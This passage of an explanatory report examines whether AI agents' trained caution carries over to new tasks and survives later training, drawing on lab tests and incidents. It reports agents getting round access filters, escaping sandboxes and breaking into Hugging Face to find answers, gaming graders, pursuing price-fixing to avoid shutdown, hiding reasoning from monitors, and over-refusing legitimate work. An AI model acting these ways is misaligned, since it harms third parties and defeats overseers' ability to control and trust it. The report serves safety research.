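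Comparisons between existing models also suggest that the trade-off is weak. Across the models and kinds of task that Liu and colleagues tested, higher scores for acting tended to go with lower scores for stopping, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping when they should, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

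The cases in which models became inactive look like the result of design faults. In each one, the model could avoid a penalty without giving anything up, or the penalties outweighed any reward it could realistically earn. Shen's agent, which could nearly always finish its tasks within the rules, had neither problem and did not become inactive.

Fear of overcaution can also lead developers to make mistakes, as when Anthropic left the tasks with legitimate obstacles out of Mythos 5's training. Comparing the model's behavior on these tasks and on matched safe versions could have helped distinguish laziness from justified stopping before Anthropic made that choice.

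## Whether trained caution carries over to unfamiliar situations

An agent can be careful in the situations it trained on and careless in unfamiliar ones. Suppose training teaches an agent to look inside a folder before deleting it. The agent may have learned to check before any step that could destroy something, or only to list files before running `rm`. Both lessons earn the same reward in training and lead to different behavior only when the agent does something new, such as cancelling a customer's subscriptions or overwriting a shared spreadsheet. Such learning can be narrow. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex got better at leaving a user's edits alone but still removed them while undoing its own.

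### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". "Aligned" means roughly that a model does what its developers and users intend. The evidence includes three tests of whether the model respects restrictions. OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards to measure the model's own behavior.

The first test starts in the middle of office work, just after Codex's automatic reviewer has blocked one of the agent's actions and told it not to try anything substantially similar. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries or exploits a flaw in the reviewer's setup. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of attempts at the highest reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying, while Astra never failed.

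In the second test, the agent's environment imposes the restriction, for example through an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes.

The third test adds an illegitimate shortcut to extremely hard security exercises. The agent can get an answer by breaking into a neighbouring system that isn't its assigned target, and it has to work out for itself that this is wrong. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the neighbouring system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

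OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra finished training. It developed the third in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which had started with exercises from the same benchmark. OpenAI says it did not build training environments with planted shortcuts to target this test or reproduce the incident. But its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. Before the release, OpenAI also listed training Astra to "respect safety restrictions" among its added safeguards. So Astra was trained in the general behaviour, though not in these versions of it.

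OpenAI added much of this explanation on 9 September, six days after the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra was better at respecting boundaries but did not explain how the tests related to its training. The revised system card describes the results as "some evidence of generalization" and warns that a score of zero does not prove that Astra would respect every restriction. The shortcut test, for instance, covers only two planted systems.

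### The critics' case

Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, did "not find it encouraging" that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero. Critics suspect that OpenAI corrected particular behaviours but not the tendency that produced them.

They point out that the gains were largest in the tests most like the known incident. Attacks fell from 55.4% to zero in the test that recreates its conditions. In another test inspired by the incident, the agent finds message board posts urging it to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of attempts and Astra in none. But in simulated coding work, serious misconduct fell by only about half. An agent that had merely learned which acts get punished would show this pattern.

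The pattern is less regular than the critics suggest. In simulated offices, unintended outcomes fell more than fivefold when neither model had a confirmation policy, and less than threefold only when both had one. The gains may also depend on how clear the boundary is. A reviewer's refusal is hard to misread, but an agent choosing between two similarly named documents may not notice that it is about to share the wrong one.

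The critics' other argument is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often suspected a test and Apollo had little time to evaluate it.

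By the critics' count, Astra reasoned about grading in about half of its attempts at the shortcut test. According to OpenAI, this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from noticing a trap. By the same critics' count, Sol reasoned about grading in nearly every attempt, yet it still attacked in more than half of them. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't make a model behave well, but it could still explain Astra's conduct if Astra expects graders to catch behavior that Sol expected them to miss.

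A monitor found reasoning that it linked to Astra's good conduct in only about 3% of the attempts where Astra behaved well. But the monitor could judge only what Astra wrote, and Astra has unusual control over its written reasoning. OpenAI told models to reason in particular ways, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra's silence about being tested is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't suspect a test than Sol's silence would be.

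### What each result can distinguish

Astra may be more careful in general, it may have learned to avoid particular acts, or it may behave better when it suspects a test. These explanations can all be partly true, and most of the results fit more than one of them.

| Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Astra took no shortcuts in a test that OpenAI says it did not train for | Astra memorised the right answer to this test | It avoids similar acts that training punished, or it recognised the trap |
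| Astra got round 19% of warnings | It recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them | It may think that nobody minds when the stakes are low |
| Serious flags were about 57% lower in simulated coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test | The improvement depends on openly suspecting a test | Astra may suspect a test without writing it down |
| Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 of AISI's simulated runs | Its restraint extends to all hard security tasks | It often considered that the targets might be simulated |

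The third result is the most useful for ordinary work, because the simulation started from real sessions. To check its realism, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated version in 42.6% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra might be better than Sol at telling them apart.

On 22 September OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model trained with the same types of data and methods as Astra, on slightly updated versions of the tests. On these versions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the reviewer in 7.3% of attempts. It tried to take the shortcut in 59.6% and succeeded in 53.0%. GPT-6 Sol tried neither, but it was only modestly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting warnings, and it followed the message board's instructions in 11% of the attempts in which it found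 the board. These results fit better with caution that carries over to some new situations and not others than with one general habit of respecting limits, which should have improved the scores more evenly.

### Experiments that vary the training

OpenAI changed many things between Sol and Astra, so comparing them can't show which kind of training carries over. Controlled experiments are more informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to protect its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases.

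Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. The researchers then got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas and the model never faced a temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final rewrite that brought the answers closer to Anthropic's written principles.

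The critics' worry also has a precedent. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to a test makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

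Blackmail is deliberate wrongdoing, so a model that learns not to commit it may still delete a folder carelessly. But the method with the best results suggests a way to train for caution. As well as rewarding the model for acting cautiously, a developer could have it explain to users why files should be backed up before they are deleted, or why finding an administrator's password in a settings file doesn't give it permission to use the password.

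Teaching a model general lessons doesn't always change how it acts as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that made good choices, another on documents about systems that made bad ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the versions ranked as expected. On most of the chat tests, training on documents about good or bad choices made no consistent difference, and on the agent tests all three versions had indistinguishable average scores. Kutasov and colleagues did improve behaviour by training on documents, but theirs included descriptions of Claude's own principles, and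 the later stages of their training included examples of good conduct.

### Why safe methods may be harder to generalise

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that part of the difficulty lies in safety itself. Their argument concerns how much the right behaviour changes when the task changes slightly. If f is the rule that gives the right behaviour for each task, its Lipschitz constant is

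Lip(f) = max ‖f(V₁) − f(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

where V₁ and V₂ are descriptions of two different tasks, the bars measure distance, and the maximum is over all such pairs. When this constant is high, two nearly identical tasks can require very different behaviour, so practice on one may be little help with the other. For example, deleting one folder takes almost the same command as deleting another, but the safe way to do it changes completely if only the first has a backup.

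Slutzky and colleagues analysed simple control problems, such as keeping a system close to a target, where a safe controller must also cope with the worst possible disturbances. They proved that the constant for safe control is at least a certain multiple of the constant for ordinary control. This multiple can be arbitrarily large, but for some systems it is below 1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the constant for safe control is higher. In simulations, the constant for safe control was consistently higher.

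They then trained a one-billion-parameter language model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks. In one version GPT-5.2 had safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it had none.

| Behaviour to imitate | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety requirements | 15.8 | 16.9 |

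The small model learned both behaviours about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over much less well to unfamiliar situations. The errors measure how far the model's actions departed from GPT-5.2's, not how harmful they were. The model learned only by imitation, so an agent that tries actions and sees the consequences might do better.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) found much better transfer for a different problem, malicious requests that spread the harm over several turns. A defence developed on 55 file-system tasks kept attack success rates at or below 13.3% in each of eight unfamiliar settings, including databases, online shopping and Reddit. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 41% to 63% of the time overall. A malicious plan may look much the same whatever the tool, but the danger in a legitimate clean-up often depends on a local fact, such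 as whether last night's backup worked.

Boldness can also carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude agents did routine coding chores and kept notes for later sessions. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of later high-stakes scenarios, compared with less than 1% without them. On one set of scenarios, its rate was almost as high in everyday life (79%) as in coding (81%), although it had formed the notes only while coding. A note written after a request to stop asking also made agents skip safety checks they could have run without bothering anyone. The boldness came from notes rather than training, but a developer who penalises needless questions only on harmless chores should test for the same effect.

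### Recognising a transgression and committing it anyway

Anthropic found that when Claude Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, its internal activity indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive. This differs from failing to recognise danger in a new setting, which is one way trained caution could fail to carry over.

Some of the evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one test, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions prohibited direct internet access and the sandbox blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, but its next command disguised the web address so that the filter would not recognise it. The tool described the internal activity at that point as a deliberate trick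 to get past the filter. The model's written reasoning had not mentioned this trick.

Anthropic cautions that the tool can invent content. If the tool describes rule-breaking, that shows the model associated its situation with rule-breaking, but not that it reasoned about the rule and decided to break it. Evidence that doesn't depend on the tool comes from Andon Labs, an outside tester. It had Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, run a simulated vending-machine business that would be shut down unless it was the most profitable. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. It refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure, so recognising that an action was wrong stopped it in some cases but not others.

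This limits what a developer can achieve by teaching only what is dangerous. If the model already represents a step as forbidden, thousands more labelled examples may improve its answers to questions about danger without changing its actions. The reward has to depend on what the agent does after it recognises the danger. In a matched pair, for example, the agent should get no reward for remarking that a database looks live if it then deletes it. Anthropic's tasks with legitimate obstacles meet this requirement, because the model was rewarded only for accepting that it could not finish.

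Teaching agents to recognise danger still helps prevent honest mistakes, such as Codex's deletions of home folders. A developer needs to find out which kind of failure is more common before choosing a remedy. One way is to pause the agent just before a harmful step and ask it what the step will do, as Anthropic did when it investigated its cybersecurity incidents.

### What a convincing test would look like

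A test of whether caution carries over should include kinds of danger that were missing from training, as well as new examples of familiar ones. If an agent was trained on files and databases, the test could involve travel bookings, payroll or laboratory equipment. Testers should report results on familiar and unfamiliar dangers side by side, because the gap between them measures how much less cautious the agent is when the danger is unfamiliar. They should also run the agent many times, because rare failures are easy to miss.

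The test should be unannounced. Outsiders could write it after training ends and keep the scenarios from the developer, so that nobody can adjust the training to improve the score. The agent also shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested, which is harder to arrange. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) checked four models for sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and measured how well they could distinguish tests from real use.

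AISI later applied improved methods to Mythos 5, whose outputs in the main evaluation never mentioned the possibility of a test. But when shown pairs of real records and synthetic copies, the model correctly identified the real one 84% of the time. So the absence of such comments doesn't prove that a test is realistic. When asked, all the models could also reliably distinguish AISI's sabotage scenarios from real use, probably in part because the scenarios had higher stakes than ordinary work. Tests of recklessness have the same weakness, since a valuable database with no backup may itself suggest a test.

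Anthropic's newer test of destructive behaviour again resumes real Claude Code sessions, which makes it more realistic, and it lets the model take up to eight actions instead of one. Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. The test covers only coding. Anthropic also chose only sessions that had gone wrong, so the test can't show whether a model would also stop when it should continue.

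OpenAI's restriction tests have a similar gap. An agent that gave up after every refusal from the reviewer would get a perfect score on the first test. OpenAI suspects that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, its smallest new model, on tests with malicious prompts reflect a broader tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. A convincing test would pair each dangerous task with a safe one that looks equally serious. This would also make evaluation awareness less useful, because an agent that suspected a test would still have to work out whether to stop or go ahead.

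Developers can also test directly whether an agent's caution depends on being watched. In a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with being graded, then gave the model coding tasks from training. The model did less of what graders seemed to like, such as announcing that it had followed instructions, and its reward for conduct fell. Most of the changes were in how it presented its work, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misconduct. Developers could use the same method on an agent about to delete a folder. If the agent stops inspecting folders first, its caution probably depended on signs that it was being tested.

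## Whether caution survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to be careful. They move on to harder programming tasks, longer projects and new tools. If those tasks reward only finished work, training may bring back shortcuts that an earlier penalty had discouraged. This completion pressure could undo an agent's caution even if the agent had passed every earlier test of it.

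### How completion pressure erodes caution

In the disk-space example, deducting 10 each time files were lost gave the careful method an average reward of 0.8 and the shortcut 0.7. If the next stage of training omits the deduction, the shortcut's average reward returns to 0.9. The agent may still be able to tell that the files matter, but inspecting the folder now lowers its average reward.

The shortcut returns faster if the agent still tries it often. If the agent takes the shortcut in one attempt in 1,000, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts include it, so training rarely reinforces it. As the shortcut becomes more common, more groups include it and the change speeds up. The agent could therefore still appear cautious in a test early in the new stage, shortly before its caution collapses.

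Developers can keep the deduction in some of the later tasks. If a share f of episodes still deducts D for each loss, the careful method has the higher average reward only when

f > 5/D

where 5 is the deduction at which the two methods tie. A deduction of 10 has to apply in more than half of the episodes, and a deduction of 50 in more than a tenth. This assumes that the agent can't tell which episodes carry the deduction. If they all use the same simulated file system, for instance, it can learn to be careful there and take shortcuts everywhere else.

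Impossible tasks add to the pressure by strongly reinforcing cheating and discouraging the agent from admitting that it is stuck. Suppose an agent attempts one eight times. It fails honestly seven times and once breaks into the grader's files and copies the answer. The average reward is 0.125, so the break-in has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest failure has an advantage of −0.125. On an easy task where all eight attempts succeeded, the same break-in would have an advantage of zero.

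Long attempts give an agent more chances to cross a limit. An agent with a 0.1% chance of crossing a limit at each step has a 2% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. The chance per step probably also rises as the agent runs out of permitted things to try.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some safeguards switched off. Agents communicated through an improvised message board, escaped their isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

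OpenAI then searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and testing attempts. It reports that its graders had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the hidden program, copied the program into its answer, and earned a reward.

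Such probing of systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, especially when the tools or internet access an agent expected were missing or broken. Some tasks in these conditions were unintentionally impossible. In May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to reach the internet through a server meant only for installing software.

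Agents also learned to leave messages for one another where nobody had intended them to. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply.

This is direct evidence that a commercial company's training rewarded its model for crossing limits while that behaviour was increasing. It is weaker evidence that training eroded caution the model already had. A more capable agent finds more flaws to exploit, so it could cross limits more often even if its restraint stayed the same. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, which most likely made the problem worse than it would be in an ordinary product.

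No outsider has checked these training findings. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days, but they concentrated on the period 7–13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the earlier training episodes were outside their scope.

Difficulty strongly affected which tasks the agents discussed on the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible.

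Agents were also more likely to use the message board at higher reasoning settings, which let a model work for longer. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products do. These results fit the idea that longer attempts give an agent more chances to cross a limit. But they come from finished models, so they show when an agent is likely to cross a limit, not how training changed its behavior.

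### Experiments that measured before and after

Later training can weaken safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid much of its training to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened that training, though less. The models in the study learned by imitating written answers and were tested on their replies to malicious users. An agent that learns by trial and error during legitimate work might change more or less than they did.

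A direct test for agents would train a model to be careful, measure its caution, train it further only to complete tasks, and measure its caution again. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came close to this test in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They took a partly trained model the size of Claude Opus and trained it further on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments in which they knew an agent could cheat.

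Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in simulated security tests. Afterwards, it broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one scenario, it was told that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It described an outside system as real and then attacked it. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons, but it still carried out its own attack.

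The same model appeared well-behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misconduct. A developer who checked its caution only with such tests would have missed the change.

The researchers chose environments that were open to cheating, so the experiment shows what happens when training often rewards cheating. Ordinary rewards for completing tasks may do less harm, but two experiments with small models suggest they can still do a good deal of damage. Shen's model broke its limits far more often after training on task reward alone, and GRPO made all of Dong and colleagues' models more harmful. Neither team had first trained its models to be careful, so both comparisons started from whatever caution the models had from their developers.

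Later training can also reduce recklessness. For example, Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning declined somewhat during reinforcement learning. Whether later training weakens caution depends largely on how often its tasks reward an agent for ignoring a limit.

### Severe misconduct in successive OpenAI models

OpenAI simulated its internal coding work with several versions of its models. A language model monitor rates the severity of any misconduct in each model's continuation of a real session, on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers serious misconduct, such as Astra's workaround in the staging workspace.

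| System card | Earlier model's severity-3 rate | New model's severity-3 rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 0.01% | GPT-5.5: 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | GPT-5.5: lower than Sol's | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 0.25% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* took the July figure for Sol, about one task in 400, from a chart in the card.

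Each row compares two models under the same conditions, but the rows can't be joined into a trend. Comparing across rows would suggest that severe misconduct rose 25-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but OpenAI warns that its severity ratings are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. OpenAI did find that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size in real internal use. Sol's rate also fell by nearly half between July and September, although it was nominally the same model.

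OpenAI raised the number of misconduct categories in the monitor's instructions from six to 11 between these two tests. More categories should make a monitor catch more. When OpenAI removed individual categories in April to see how well the monitor would recognise unfamiliar misconduct, it still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Sol's rate still fell after OpenAI added categories, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the mix of sessions. The April card drew on sessions from GPT-5.4 Thinking and an early GPT-5.5, and the July card on sessions from GPT-5.5 and an early Sol.

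Borderline cases add more uncertainty. The April monitor caught 97.6% of clear severity-3 cases in repeated tests on 21 real transcripts, but it rated 63 borderline cases as severity 3 only 69% of the time. When the true rate is around one in 1,000, a small change in how the monitor rates borderline cases can greatly change the measured rate.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is the most reliable, because both models continued the same tasks and the gap between Astra's 34 flags and Sol's 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But OpenAI found that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol, so the improvement didn't extend to every kind of overreach. The monitor also relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, which could explain some of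 the fall.

Even a perfect comparison of versions would not show how later training affected caution, because versions can also differ in earlier training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes at several stages, including pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text). For the same reason, the scores for destructive actions, which rose and fell from one version to the next, do not show the effect of later training either.

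To isolate the effect of one training stage, a developer would have to save the model before that stage, continue training one copy with the relevant tasks and another without them, and test both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to support experiments of this kind, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how behaviour changes.

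### Keeping caution in every stage

The most obvious remedy is to keep deducting reward for reckless steps in every later task, so that the shortcut never again yields a net gain in reward. OpenAI's planned alignment reward models would do something close to this.

Shen's results support full coverage, because unpenalised temptations in a minority of tasks were enough to make violations habitual. They also cast doubt on Li and Shi's advice to fade a penalty once the agent complies. Fading is fairly safe for a rule that doesn't make the task harder, like most of Li and Shi's. But when breaking the rule helps the agent finish the task, the incentive to break it returns as soon as the penalty is gone.

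A penalty in every environment also requires maintaining a working detector in each one, which is a lot of work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated reviews as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer.

It may be easier to mix episodes that train caution into the whole run and leave the other tasks unchanged. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's later experiment with Mythos 5, in which a model trained with added tasks that contained legitimate obstacles showed less biased reasoning than the released version. Both started from the same checkpoint, so this is one of the few results that provide stronger evidence than a comparison of versions could. Anthropic also reports that training environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially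 reduce cheating.

Mixing special episodes into training has two weaknesses. If the episodes are few (a small f), the deduction in them (D) has to be large. The agent may also learn to be careful only in those episodes if they look different from ordinary work. Developers can reduce the second problem by altering ordinary tasks, as Anthropic did, so that a dangerous episode begins exactly like a safe one.

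### Caution first or caution last

OpenAI also wants to teach caution before reinforcement learning begins. It is adding pretraining material about destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and strengthening its filters for machine-written text from which a model could learn bad habits. It hopes this will make the model less inclined to try reckless methods. Even a modest reduction in that tendency at the start would slow the return of a shortcut during later training.

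Some evidence suggests that text seen early in training affects a model's later behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat its graders but contained no examples of it doing so. Some documents made the models cheat more often, and others less often. Text about recklessness could therefore help or harm, and many stories about agents deleting databases might teach a model that agents do this.

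It is less clear whether the effect survives later training. OpenAI trained models on documents about fictional AI systems, then on maths and coding. The documents' effect on multiple-choice answers lasted, but the models showed no difference in how they acted as agents. Either the later training removed the effect on their conduct, or the documents had never changed it much.

If caution is trained last instead, no later stage can weaken it before release, but bad habits may be well established by then. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments. It learned to cheat and, without being trained to, also began to attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found some of the same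 effect outside Anthropic's environments.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. It behaved well in conversation-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A final stage of caution training would therefore have to use long tasks with tools. Shen's late penalty reduced violations without ending them, which supports the same conclusion.

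Even when caution training comes last, the model may be trained again. The pressure to act recklessly returns if a company adapts the model to its own software by rewarding task completion, or if the developer builds the next version on this one. For agents, there is better evidence for training caution throughout than for training it only at the start or only at the end.

### Impossible tasks and honest failure

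Other remedies deal with the pressure itself. Anthropic has found that faulty training environments contribute disproportionately to misconduct, especially those where an agent can cheat or has to cheat to succeed. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as rewarding cheating or containing broken tasks. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairing them.

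Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. Its released models misbehaved less than the model it deliberately trained on flawed environments did in the same simulations, which supports that view. But that model was trained only on environments with known flaws, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helps to repair a tenth of the environments in a normal mixture.

Testers can apply the same remedy. Anthropic now asks outside organisations to confirm that each security exercise is solvable before running it. This may be impractical for the hardest tasks, since nobody knows whether a solution exists until somebody finds one. OpenAI had good reason to include tasks that no model had solved, because a test of solved tasks can't measure progress.

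Removing every impossible task from training would also leave an agent with no practice in giving up. An agent that has always found a solution in training may learn to act as if one always exists. Anthropic's deliberately impossible tasks let agents practice giving up. They also reveal cheating, because an agent can't pass them any other way.

Suppose an agent that is stuck estimates a chance m that the task is impossible. Admitting failure earns 1 if that is true and 0 if it isn't. If the task is possible, carrying on succeeds with probability s and earns 1. The agent should stop when

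m > (1 − m)s

If the agent's remaining chance of success is 5%, it should stop once the chance that the task is impossible exceeds about 4.8%. If its chance of success is 50%, it should stop only once the chance that the task is impossible exceeds a third. The agent therefore has a reason to keep working only while it is making progress. If a developer instead gave the same reward for admitting failure on every task, the agent would do best to give up at once.

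This works only if cheating isn't rewarded. When an agent can steal an answer and the grader accepts it, s is close to 1 and stopping is rarely worthwhile. OpenAI plans to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures. That would help with agents that pretend to have finished, but an honest agent could still break into a system and then report it.

### Stopping a run

Developers can also monitor reckless behaviour during training and intervene when it passes a set level. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

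That is more reliable than trying to train a habit away afterwards, but someone has to notice in time. The finished model also still had faults, as the reckless episodes in Mythos Preview's training records show.

OpenAI's experience supports setting the threshold in advance. On 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in the same security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After the incident, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

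Severe acts are too rare to make a good threshold on their own. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a sample of 1,000 episodes would probably contain none, and a developer would need about 20,000 episodes to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. Milder overreach is common enough to measure daily, so it can give an earlier warning if it rises and falls with severe acts.

A threshold can also favour models whose recklessness the monitor misses. If a developer keeps going back to an earlier checkpoint until the monitor no longer raises an alarm, the final model may be careful, or it may be reckless in ways the monitor doesn't detect. METR (2026) warned in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because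 that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
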